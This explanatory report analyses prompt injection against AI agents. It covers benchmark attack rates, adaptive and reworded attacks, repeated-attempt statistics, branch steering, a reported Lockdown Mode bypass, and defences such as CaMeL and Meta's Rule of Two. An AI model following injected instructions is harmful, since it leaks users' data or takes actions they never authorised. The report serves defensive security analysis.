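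#### Reading a zero

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on the Opus 5 browser agent succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. The September card also lists no successful attacks on Fable 5.1, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in browser use with auto mode. Without the safeguards, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 7 of 110 scenarios.

Even if the 110 scenarios were a random sample of real ones, zero successful attacks would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.7% at the usual 95% confidence level. The sample wasn't random, though. Testers developed the attacks on an older model, Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then reused them on the newer models. An attacker who worked directly against auto mode might do better.

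The same model's score can also change when the test changes. The Decoder reports an attack success rate of 2.0% against Opus 5 after 15 attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark, while the September card reports 4.8%. By the time of the second figure, the benchmark had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and the tests had begun to include the handover to an older model. A difference of this size between two companies' reports could therefore come entirely from differences in their tests.

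In the September version, the best model from another company was Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, with 9.2% after 15 attempts. Most of the others were between 24% and 53%. The comparison has weaknesses in both directions. Gray Swan tested Claude models without Anthropic's injection safeguards, while the public versions of other models may have included theirs. Anthropic also left out models that competitors had targeted in the recent competitions, because attacks tailored to a model make that model look worse. But the benchmark is a single test that an outside company ran, unlike figures taken from separate system cards.

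### Attackers who adapt

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published *The Attacker Moves Second*, which examined 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The original tests were accurate for the attacks they used, but those attacks had been designed before the defence existed.

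Anthropic cites that paper when it warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security. The jump from 2.68% to 90.93% for Opus 5 is a similar effect in a newer model. Anthropic's report on Opus 4.8 also covers the company's first live bug bounty for prompt injection, a week in which outsiders could try to attack the model.

An attacker can sometimes succeed by rewording a request, without a trained program. In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim worded one kind of request for a secret five ways and tried each wording ten times on GPT-4o. The average success rate was 52%, but individual wordings ranged from 0% to 100%. A second kind of request averaged 14%, with a range of 0% to 70%. The average reflects the researchers' choice of wordings more than it reflects the model. A benchmark that uses one wording for each attack has the same problem, and a developer who reports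 0% may have tested a wording that never works.

Writing a successful attack from scratch was much harder than reusing a page that already worked. Thirteen new pages, tried ten times each, all failed. A single successful attack that becomes public can therefore be valuable to people who couldn't have written it.

The team also tried some of its pages on the ChatGPT product, with an invented secret in the researchers' own account. None of the 48 valid trials leaked the secret. That result is compatible with a true leak rate of up to 7.4%, and it doesn't show whether a newer model, a filter, stricter system instructions or something else stopped the attacks. Yang and colleagues used another technique and got ChatGPT 5.3 to follow a web page's instruction in 72% of attempts. The two tests had different goals and can't be ranked, but either one alone gives a very incomplete idea of the product.

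### Whether more capable models resist better

If a model follows injected text because it misunderstands its situation, a more capable model should do so less often. The openly worded attacks in Rahman and Kim's study fit this idea, succeeding in 19.5% of attempts against Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, 10% against GPT-4o-mini and none against GPT-4o. Rewording the attacks raised the rates to 62.5% for both smaller models and 40% for GPT-4o. Across all six models in the study, those that best resisted openly worded attacks did not consistently resist reworded ones best.

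Robustness doesn't follow a simple pattern across Anthropic's models either. Anthropic found Opus 4.8 somewhat less robust than the older Opus 4.7 in several settings, including prompt injection, until it added safeguards. Mythos 5 set a record on the Gray Swan benchmark but scored between Opus 4.8 and another earlier model on coding and computer-use safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 says the model is no more capable overall than Fable 5, but Opus 5 was slightly more resistant on the September version of the benchmark, with an attack success rate of 4.8% after 15 attempts, compared with 6.5% for Fable 5.

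Sonnet 5 is the clearest exception. It belongs to a cheaper and less capable line than Opus and Fable, yet without probes it had the lowest attack success rate in both coding tests and the browser test. The Fable models' handover to Opus 4.8 explains some of Sonnet 5's lead over them, but it can't explain all of it, because the stronger attacker also succeeded against Opus 5 and Fable 5 when they produced the answers themselves.

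Reasoning doesn't consistently make models more resistant to attack. With reasoning on, the stronger coding attacker's success rate fell from 40% to 19% against Sonnet 5 but rose from 85% to 91% against Opus 5.

Newer models resist familiar attacks far better than those of 2024, and the improvement seems to be continuing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test it includes. Newer models are usually more capable and have also had more training against injection, so the trend doesn't show how much each contributes. The exceptions suggest that training against injection matters more, so a buyer can't assume that the most capable model is also the hardest to attack.

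### What repeated attempts add

An attacker who fails can often try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A success rate that looks negligible for one email can therefore be a serious risk when an attacker keeps trying. Keeping the chance of any success in 100 attempts below 1% would require a success rate of about 0.01% per attempt.

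Real attempts are rarely independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports three measured values for Opus 4.5, an earlier Claude model, in a Gray Swan test using very strong attacks. The middle column shows the formula's predictions based on the first value.

| Attempts | If independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
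| 100 | 99% | 63% |

The formula fits fairly well for ten attempts and badly for 100, because an average hides differences between scenarios. If an attack always works in one of 100 scenarios and never works in the other 99, the average success rate is 1%. But an attacker who makes 100 attempts on one randomly chosen scenario still has only a 1% chance of success, because repeating the attack doesn't help in the 99 scenarios where it can't work.

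Opus 4.6 shows the same levelling off. VentureBeat reports that when the model operated a computer through its screen without safeguards, a single injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one in 200 would almost certainly succeed at that rate, but the measured success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. Those percentages match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, the number in Anthropic's later computer test. If the earlier test also had 14 scenarios, the model resisted all 200 attempts in three of them even without safeguards.

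The formula can also underestimate an attacker's success, because attempts aren't always independent. Using their set of five wordings, Rahman and Kim calculated that an attacker would succeed 52% of the time with one wording, 82% with two different wordings and 96% with three. The formula gives 77% for two and 89% for three. Some of the five wordings worked nearly every time, so after one failed, the remaining wordings were more likely to work. An attacker who learns from failures, as Shade and OpenAI's attacking model do during training, can gain even more.

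Defenders can also change the odds by recording failed injections. A company that notices the first failed attempt may block the sender or repair the flaw before the tenth, but without records the attacker can try as often as they like.

If an attacker sends the same email to 1,000 assistants and each has a 1% chance of following it, the expected number of successes is ten. Anthropic makes a similar point about injections in email, which don't have to target anyone in particular. The expected number is the same even if the outcomes are not independent, but the results may vary more. For example, if the assistants all use the same model and settings, the email may fail nearly everywhere or succeed nearly everywhere.

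### Attacks in real use

Google said in August 2025 that it rarely saw such attacks in practice. By 2026 there was good evidence that people were attempting them. Barracuda had found phishing emails with text meant for the reader's AI assistant, and Khodayari and colleagues had confirmed more than 12,000 injections on public web pages. Both findings are consistent with Google's statement, since the web injections were rare and many came from site owners protecting their own content.

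An injection in a phishing email is evidence of an attempted attack. To establish harm, an investigator would also need to show that an assistant read the message and followed the injected text, and that data or money then reached the attacker. Khodayari and colleagues found that assistants rarely follow ordinary web injections.

Some writers treat weaker evidence as proof of active exploitation. Chu says two cases confirm it: an AI-assisted spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed, and ShadowPrompt, a vulnerability in Claude's browser extension. In the spying campaign, however, the attackers used an AI system as their own tool and didn't take over a victim's assistant. ShadowPrompt shows that an attack was possible, not that a criminal carried one out.

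VentureBeat's account of Opus 4.8's injection results also includes a warning from the security company CrowdStrike that attackers use AI to do damage sooner after breaking in. That threat is real, but it is not evidence of how often attackers hijack AI assistants.

Confirmed losses are much rarer than attempts. The $47,000 loss in Brodt and colleagues' collection came from a public game, and nobody has reported a victim of the five Copilot chains. OpenAI says it can train Atlas on attacks it observes on its products, which implies that it looks for them, but it doesn't say how many it has seen.

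Barracuda and CrowdStrike sell protection and benefit if customers think attacks are common, while Google, OpenAI and Anthropic sell assistants and benefit if customers think attacks are rare or under control. Only the companies that run the assistants have the records to show how common attacks are and how often they succeed. Counts of how many injections their filters flagged, how many the model followed, and how many led to a loss would be the most useful data they could publish.

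Such counts would have to be totals across all users, because a risk that is tiny for each user can be large for the company. Suppose a million people use an assistant that reads 1,000 outside emails a month for each of them, one email in 100,000 contains an injection, and 1% of injections succeed. With these invented numbers, a typical user would receive an injection about once in eight years, but the company would still have 100 successful attacks every month.

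## Limiting what an assistant can combine

Several defences assume that some injections will succeed and limit what each one can achieve. They restrict what an assistant may do once it has read untrusted content, whether or not anyone recognises that content as an attack. For example, an injection can't leak data if the assistant has no way to send it out, or steal money if the assistant can't pay invoices.

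### Sources, sinks and Safe Url

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) explains how the company applies this idea to ChatGPT. OpenAI borrows source-and-sink analysis from ordinary software security. A source is a way for an attacker to influence the system, such as a web page the agent reads. A sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as following a link or sending information to a third party. An attacker needs both, so a developer can list the sources and sinks and put a check wherever a source could lead to a sink.

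For the meeting request, incoming mail is a source and the tool that sends mail is a sink. Unlike the lethal trifecta, a source-sink pair does not have to include private data, so the analysis also covers an email that makes the agent cancel the meeting.

OpenAI doesn't think a filter on incoming text is enough. It says the most effective injections now resemble social engineering, which manipulates people with plausible stories. Outside researchers reported one in 2025 that worked 50% of the time in testing. OpenAI argues that recognising such a text is as hard as recognising a lie, and that the filter often lacks the context to do it.

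Safe Url, OpenAI's check on whether an exact web address was already public, operates at the sink. If information from the conversation is about to go to a third party, ChatGPT either shows the user that information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to try another way. The check also covers pages and bookmarks the agent opens in Atlas, and searches and page visits by Deep Research, ChatGPT's tool for long research tasks.

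OpenAI checks the exact address because a link to a trusted site may forward the request somewhere else. Such forwarding made it possible to bypass Copilot's list of permitted addresses.

Safe Url inevitably interrupts some harmless requests, because useful links can also contain personal details. OpenAI gives the example of a car search link that reveals the user's home city to the search service. ChatGPT also requires confirmation for every link to a website whose owner has asked OpenAI not to catalogue its pages.

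OpenAI says most of the attacks it knows of fail because the model refuses, and Safe Url is needed only in the rare remaining cases. OpenAI gives no counts for either group. Safe Url checks only data sent in web requests, so a tool that sends email needs its own safeguard.

### The comparison with social engineering

OpenAI compares the agent to a customer service employee who can grant refunds. The employee deals with people who may lie or make threats, and the employer expects some of them to succeed. Software caps the refunds and flags suspicious emails to limit the damage one deceived employee can do. OpenAI recommends asking what controls a person in the same job would face and applying them to the agent.

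OpenAI had already compared prompt injection to scams and social engineering in its December 2025 post about Atlas. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* called that comparison misleading, because social engineering exploits human weaknesses such as inattention and time pressure, while prompt injection exploits a technical flaw in language models. A company can train its staff to be careful, but only OpenAI can repair its product. The Decoder said the comparison shifts responsibility to users, or suggests that agents may fall for scams because people do.

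OpenAI's customer service example is the best reply to this, although it came three months later and doesn't mention the article. In the example, the agent is deceived rather than the user, and the employer provides the remedy. A cap on refunds works equally well whether the employee was tired or the model mistook data for an instruction. Read this way, the comparison makes the developer more responsible, because the developer can't wait for a model that nobody can fool.

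The Decoder's concern about responsibility is still partly valid. OpenAI's advice to Atlas users in December included checking confirmation requests carefully and avoiding broad instructions, which leaves users with part of the work of preventing attacks.

Comparing an assistant to an employee also understates the scale of the problem, because text that fools one copy of an assistant may fool every copy, while a story that fools one employee may fail with the next. If a shop caps each refund at €50, a refund from one deceived employee costs it at most €50, but 10,000 deceived copies of an assistant could cost it €500,000 by issuing one refund each. The shop would therefore also need a limit on total refunds.

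### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the same assumption into a design rule. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

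Changing state means altering something that lasts, such as a file or a booking. If a task needs all three properties, the agent shouldn't work unsupervised. A person has to approve its actions, or the developer needs another reliable way to check them.

An assistant that prepares a user for a client meeting normally has all three. Each way of complying with the rule costs the user something different:

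| Property removed | What the assistant can still do | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| A | Read notes that only the user can edit, send mail, change the calendar | The client's emails, shared files and news |
| B | Search the web for public information about the client | The agenda, earlier offers and the price list |
| C | Read the calendar, mail and files, and write a briefing for the user | Live web searches, automatic replies and file sharing |

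Removing A, the processing of untrusted input, would defeat the purpose of the request. Meta gives the example of an email agent that processes only messages from trusted senders, such as close friends. But a client would seldom qualify, and even a colleague's message may quote a stranger.

Removing C, the ability to change state or communicate externally, suits the request best because a briefing only has to reach the user. The assistant can still draft a follow-up email, which the user reads and sends. However, it can't run a live web search after opening the mailbox, because the search terms may reveal what it has read. For the same reason, its answer can't load outside images. Saving a memory changes state, so it would need the user's approval.

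Changing the order of the steps can restore some of the web research. Meta allows an agent to move from one pair of properties to another within a session, provided an attack can never go from A through B to C. The assistant could first search the web for the client's name, without access to private data, and then permanently lose web access before it opened the mailbox. The briefing would still include the news, but if the client's latest email mentioned a competitor, the assistant couldn't look the competitor up unless the user approved the search.

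Meta says the rule reduces the severity of the risk "deterministically", meaning the protection doesn't depend on the model's judgement. This is true only if the developer knows every way data can leave, and the attacks on Rovo and on Copilot's code interpreter showed how easily a company can overlook one.

The rule also depends on what counts as sensitive. An agent with no private data can still damage anything it can change, so a developer should treat the calendar as a sensitive system even if its entries contain nothing private. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't prevent less serious results of an injection, such as misinformation in the agent's answer, so a planted document could still distort the briefing in the version without C.

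### CaMeL: separating the plan from the data

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, keeps the whole capabilities that the Rule of Two removes, but controls what data can reach them. Debenedetti and colleagues introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), building on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide an assistant between two language models. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) wrote that he had seen "alarmingly little progress" against prompt injection in two and a half years until this paper.

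Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give an example in which the assistant has to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him the time of a meeting. CaMeL handles such a task as follows:

1. A planning model sees the user's request but none of the messages in the channel. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: read the channel, find Bob's address, send the message.
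2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the channel's messages.
3. A second model reads the messages and returns an email address. This model has no tools, so text in the channel can't make it send anything.
4. The interpreter stores the address with labels that record where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before the program sends the message, a security policy examines the recipient, the text and their labels, and allows or refuses the action. According to TechSpot, CaMeL can also ask the user to confirm.

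The planning model never receives the address itself. It refers to the address by a variable name, much as a parameterised query uses a placeholder for a customer's name.

#### What the guarantee covers

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the first part of the guarantee as control-flow integrity, meaning that every run stays within a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. So a message in the channel, however persuasive, can't add a step that forwards the user's mail.

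The message could still cause the second model to return the wrong address, and the program would then send Bob's message to a stranger. Only the labels and policies protect against this. In Nikolaou and colleagues' version, each value has one of four levels, from most to least trusted:

trusted < user < untrusted < output of the second model

A value that the program calculates from others gets the highest level among them:

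level(v) = max { level(u) : v depends on u }

Bob's address therefore gets the fourth level, because the second model extracted it. One of the policies in *CaMeLoT* requires that, at every step of every possible run,

sends a direct message → the recipient is trusted

The plan for Bob fails this test even if nobody has attacked the channel. The user asked the assistant to find the address there, and the policy can't distinguish a correct address from a planted one. The user would have to supply the address or approve it, or the company would have to accept a weaker policy.

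CaMeL also doesn't guarantee that the second model's output is true. If that model summarises a false document for a briefing, the briefing will be wrong even though the plan ran correctly.

#### Results on AgentDojo

Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo to teams of agents, in which one agent receives the request and delegates parts of it to specialists. They ran 949 attacked cases for each model and arrangement. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

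| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | CaMeL extended to the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

CaMeL clearly helped the two models that were easy to attack. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without it, so this test can't measure what CaMeL would add to that model. The researchers warn that GPT-5.5's result may reflect the attacks in the benchmark more than general resistance. There is more reason to expect CaMeL to withstand new attacks, because an attacker can't add a step to the plan by rewording the attack.

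CaMeL appeared much less useful in an earlier test. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, reports a test of CaMeL's published code on the original AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. SecureClaw's developers had to adapt CaMeL's code for the comparison and had an interest in the result, so CaMeL may be able to complete more than 29.

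The loss in usefulness seems to depend on the model. Peters-Gill and colleagues also tested 112 industrial maintenance tasks without attacks. Using CaMeL in each agent reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the two strongest models. Most of the failures occurred because CaMeL fixed the plan before the assistant had seen any data. An ordinary agent can add a step when it finds something unexpected, while CaMeL can only follow paths already in its plan.

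Those figures don't include the usefulness lost when security policies are on. Peters-Gill and colleagues switched off all the policies because any choice of them would have been arbitrary, so they measured protection of the plan but not of the data that flows through it. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that switching the policies on halves CaMeL's usefulness on AgentDojo's banking tasks. A buyer shouldn't expect both the modest loss of usefulness measured with the policies off and the full guarantee that comes with them on.

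#### Later work in 2026

In Peters-Gill and colleagues' test, applying CaMeL to each agent separately did not fully protect a team of agents. The few attacks that succeeded all involved untrusted data that one agent had included in its instructions to another. Chang and colleagues' team of agents had failed at a similar handover. Peters-Gill and colleagues' extension of CaMeL gives agents separate channels for instructions and data, and keeps the labels attached to the data. It reduced performance on the maintenance tasks by a further 3.2 percentage points on average.

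Nikolaou and colleagues added a check of the whole plan before it runs. Their software maps all the paths the plan could take and tests the map against the rules. If a path would break a rule, the planning model receives a description of it and tries to repair the plan. The check avoids wasting work on a plan that would fail at its last step, but it treats loops cautiously, so it may reject some safe plans.

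An agent that operates a computer through its screen is harder to plan for because nobody knows in advance what the screen will show. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write out many alternatives beforehand. The plans averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about four branches on AgentDojo. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

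Foerster and colleagues also describe a remaining weakness that they call branch steering. An attacker can't add a branch to the plan, but false information on the screen may determine which existing branch the agent takes. Similarly, if an office assistant's plan includes a branch for a client cancelling, a false cancellation could make the assistant remove the meeting from the calendar.

Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's labels can miss information that a program reveals through its choice of branch. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) similarly finds that labels that track only the data are not enough for every plan. CaMeL has a strict mode designed to fix this problem.

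Garby and colleagues built an alternative and used the proof checker Lean to verify proofs about its label tracking. Their central theorem is that an observer who can't tell two sets of inputs apart can't tell the results apart either, except perhaps by whether the program finishes. Their agent completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without policies, even though its own checks were always on, and attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. This suggests that much of the drop in completed tasks under CaMeL's policies is avoidable, at least for banking tasks.

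### ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

OpenAI chose a simpler restriction for people who handle sensitive data. In February 2026 it announced Lockdown Mode, an optional setting for its enterprise, education and healthcare plans (*Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*). The setting began to reach personal and small-business accounts on 4 June. OpenAI originally intended it for a small group, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and says most users don't need it.

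The mode limits the last stage of data theft, in which information leaves the conversation. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* lists the effects:

| Feature | In Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Only stored copies of pages, which may be out of date |
| Images | ChatGPT may not show them in ordinary answers or fetch them from the web |
| Deep Research and Agent Mode | Off |
| Canvas, a workspace for text and code | The code can't connect to the network |
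| Files | ChatGPT can't download them for analysis, but can use those the user uploads |
| Memory, uploads and shared conversations | No change |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | No change to its network access |

On personal accounts, the mode also blocks live access to connected services and any changes to them that conflict with its protections. A user preparing for a meeting would have to upload the relevant emails and files. In a company workspace, administrators decide which apps remain available. They could let the assistant read the calendar and mailbox but not send anything, which would follow the Rule of Two by leaving out property C.

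OpenAI advises administrators to consider who could see the result of each action. It recommends against any action that writes to a service if an outsider could see what it wrote. Reading from a trusted app is less likely to leak data, but it still brings in sensitive data that an attacker might extract some other way.

Willison (2026) welcomed the mode because its limits are fixed and no AI system evaluates them, so an attacker can't persuade a model to lift them. He also inferred that ChatGPT's default settings don't provide robust protection against a determined attempt to steal data. That inference is fair, but it gives little indication of how often such attempts succeed. When the mode reached personal accounts, OpenAI stated in its FAQ that prompt injection "is not currently a major risk", according to The Decoder. OpenAI now calls it a known security risk on its help page.

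Lockdown Mode doesn't stop injected text from reaching the model, and a poisoned upload can still produce a false answer. OpenAI also doesn't guarantee that the mode will keep data from leaving. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Check Point found a way to get data out that the mode did not cover, and that OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September 2026.

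Users can switch the mode off for a single chat, which makes it more practical. However, they are most likely to switch it off when a task needs mail, files and the web together, which is also when the protection would matter most.

### Narrow permissions

An assistant doesn't need all of its user's rights. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there. For the meeting, the assistant needs to read one calendar entry, the correspondence with the participants and the client's folder. It doesn't need to read the payroll or delete files.

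Considus' *Prompt injection, where each Proton Bridge MCP defence stops* (2026) describes a mail connector that applies this principle through three settings. The first gives the assistant no tools that change mail or files, the second lets it sort messages and write drafts, and the third also lets it send. Considus, which makes the connector, withholds forbidden tools entirely because a model that can see a tool it is supposed to refuse might be manipulated into using it.

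In the setting that allows sending, the connector also restricts the recipients. It accepts only addresses that have appeared as a sender or recipient in the headers of the user's mail, so it refuses an address that has appeared only in the text of a message or in an attachment. The user can add exceptions in a settings file that the assistant can't reach. This is a much simpler version of CaMeL's labels, applied to one kind of data, and it doesn't need a second model. It is less convenient when a client asks the user to copy in a colleague at a new address, because users then have to send that email themselves or add an exception.

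Narrow permissions are the simplest protection when the user knows in advance what a task needs. They work less well for open-ended requests, since the useful document may be in a folder that nobody thought to include. Somebody also has to maintain them. An employee who repeatedly finds that the assistant can't open a file will probably ask for broader access, and few people ask for it to be narrowed again.

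### Separate sessions

Starting a new session gives the assistant an empty context, so text from a web page it read earlier can no longer influence it. A user could research the client in one session and write to the team in another. This is why Meta's rule applies to each session separately.

Separating sessions does not work if something carries the attacker's text from one to the other. Memory can do this without the user noticing, as CoSnitch and Rehberger's demonstrations showed, and Lockdown Mode does not change memory. A user who copies the first session's summary into the second also copies anything an attacker managed to put in it. Separate sessions are most useful when memory is off and only a few simple facts, such as a date or a price, pass between them.

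### Confirmation and approval fatigue

Nearly every measure described so far falls back on asking the user, and in those cases the protection depends on how carefully the user checks the request. Safe Url asks about an unfamiliar address, Meta's approach asks about a task with all three properties, and CaMeL asks when a policy can't allow an action.

People who see many approval requests tend to approve them without reading, a problem called approval fatigue. OpenAI designed Safe Url partly to avoid it, and Meta lists blind confirmation as one way a design can fail even if it follows Meta's rule. Neither company publishes figures on how often users approve a harmful action.

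Frequent approval requests can make an attack harder for the user to catch. Suppose an assistant asks for approval 20 times each working day, or about 5,000 times a year, and one of those requests results from an attack. The user has to refuse that request after thousands that were fine. If the assistant asks only before it writes to a new recipient, and this happens once a week, the user has to find one bad request among about 50.

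Choi and colleagues found that user approval gave little protection when the on-screen explanation relied on the attacker's false data. The software should therefore show the actual recipient and the full text it is about to send, without relying on the model's description of them. It should also record the user's answer directly. Considus calls its own confirmation step "a speed bump and not a wall" because the assistant reports whether the user has agreed, and could be deceived into reporting an agreement that never happened.

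Limiting the assistant to saving drafts avoids some of these problems. The user then has to open the message to send it, and sees it as it will appear to the recipient. A hurried user may still send it unread, but sending email is familiar, and most people already feel responsible for what they send.

### The measures compared

| Measure | What it blocks | What it costs | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
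| Safe Url | Quiet leaks through web addresses | Warnings about some harmless links | Leaks through mail or other tools, false answers |
| Rule of Two without C | Data theft and unwanted changes, if the developer finds every way out | Live searches, automatic replies and sharing | False answers, overlooked ways out |
| CaMeL without policies | Steps that the user's request didn't call for | Tasks whose steps depend on what the assistant reads | Wrong recipients or amounts, branch steering, false answers |
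| CaMeL with policies | Also many misuses of data within the plan | Half the usefulness in one set of banking tasks | Gaps in the labels, false answers |
| Lockdown Mode | Most outgoing requests from ChatGPT | Live web, agents and, on personal accounts, live connectors | Overlooked ways out, Codex, false answers |
| Narrow permissions | Access and actions the task doesn't need | Setup, maintenance and some failed requests | Misuse of whatever access is left |
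| Separate sessions | Direct influence of one task's text on another | Repeated work and lost connections | Anything that memory or copied text carries over |
| User confirmation | Harmful actions that the user notices | Time and attention | Fatigue, misleading explanations |

Combining several of these measures works better than combining two filters, because filters tend to miss the same well-disguised attacks, while removing the send tool is equally effective against all of them. For the meeting request, a company could give the assistant read-only access to the calendar, the relevant mail and one folder. It could run the web research first, in a session without private data, and have the assistant save any reply as a draft. The user would still get a briefing based on every source and would lose little more than automatic sending and follow-up searches.

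That arrangement does little to prevent false answers, since an assistant that reads the client's documents has to be open to influence from them. Its drawbacks would also be much greater for an assistant meant to answer customers or book travel overnight, when nobody is there to approve its actions. Meta acknowledges that such background tasks are difficult to fit into its rule and hopes that a second AI system may eventually supervise them. The safeguard would then again depend on a model's judgement, and an attacker might be able to deceive that model too.
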